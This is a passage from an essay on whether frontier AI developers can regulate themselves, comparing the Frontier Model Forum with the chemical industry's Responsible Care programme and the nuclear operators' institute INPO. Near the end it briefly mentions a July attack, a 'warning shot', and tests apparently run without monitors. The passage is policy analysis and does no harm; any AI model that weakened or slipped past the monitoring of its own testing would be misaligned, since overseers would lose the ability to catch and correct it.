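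If the same pattern holds in AI, developers will probably follow guidance on protecting their models from theft without much prompting. Guidance on disclosing near misses is more like the pollution codes, because disclosure embarrasses the company and mostly benefits others. OpenAI's behaviour over the wiki fits this, although one company's conduct in one year is weak evidence.

The trade association later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The pollution studies cover the period before that change, so they show how the programme worked when independent certification was not required.

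### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum said AI developers could learn from how the nuclear energy industry handles safety information.

INPO oversees its members far more closely than the Forum does. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends days or weeks at each plant, watching people work and interviewing them. INPO then grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO has discussed them at meetings of the companies' chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers. A bad grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

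The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up the nuclear industry's self-regulation and can shut a plant down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how this mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The industry's own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

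Rees's title refers to the industry's shared fate. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, so each had a strong interest in the others' safety. They also had little to lose by helping one another, because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

Plants became much more reliable after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because every operator joined, leaving researchers no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, after years of visits from both INPO and the commission, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

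| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Members of the trade association; many chemical firms stayed out | Every US nuclear operator | Six developers |
| Inspections | No independent inspection required | Regular visits by INPO staff and engineers from other companies | None published |
| Consequences of poor performance | No explicit sanctions | Embarrassment before other chief executives and higher insurance costs | None published |
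| Regulator in the background | Enforced pollution laws and compulsory emissions reports | Licenses plants and can close them | No federal licence for models; some state laws on transparency |

The Forum looks much more like early Responsible Care than like INPO, but it lacks the compulsory public record that Responsible Care had of the harm its members were supposed to reduce. The government did force Anthropic's models offline in June, but through an emergency order that the company considered arbitrary. Nuclear operators, by contrast, knew what the commission inspected and why it might close a plant.

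It is harder to judge whether frontier developers share a fate. AI executives often say that one disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, and OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for the world. But frontier developers compete much more fiercely than electricity companies did, and Google engineers who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a lot about its next model. A team without commercial ties could do the same work, and it might have asked in June, before the attack, which tests were running without monitors.
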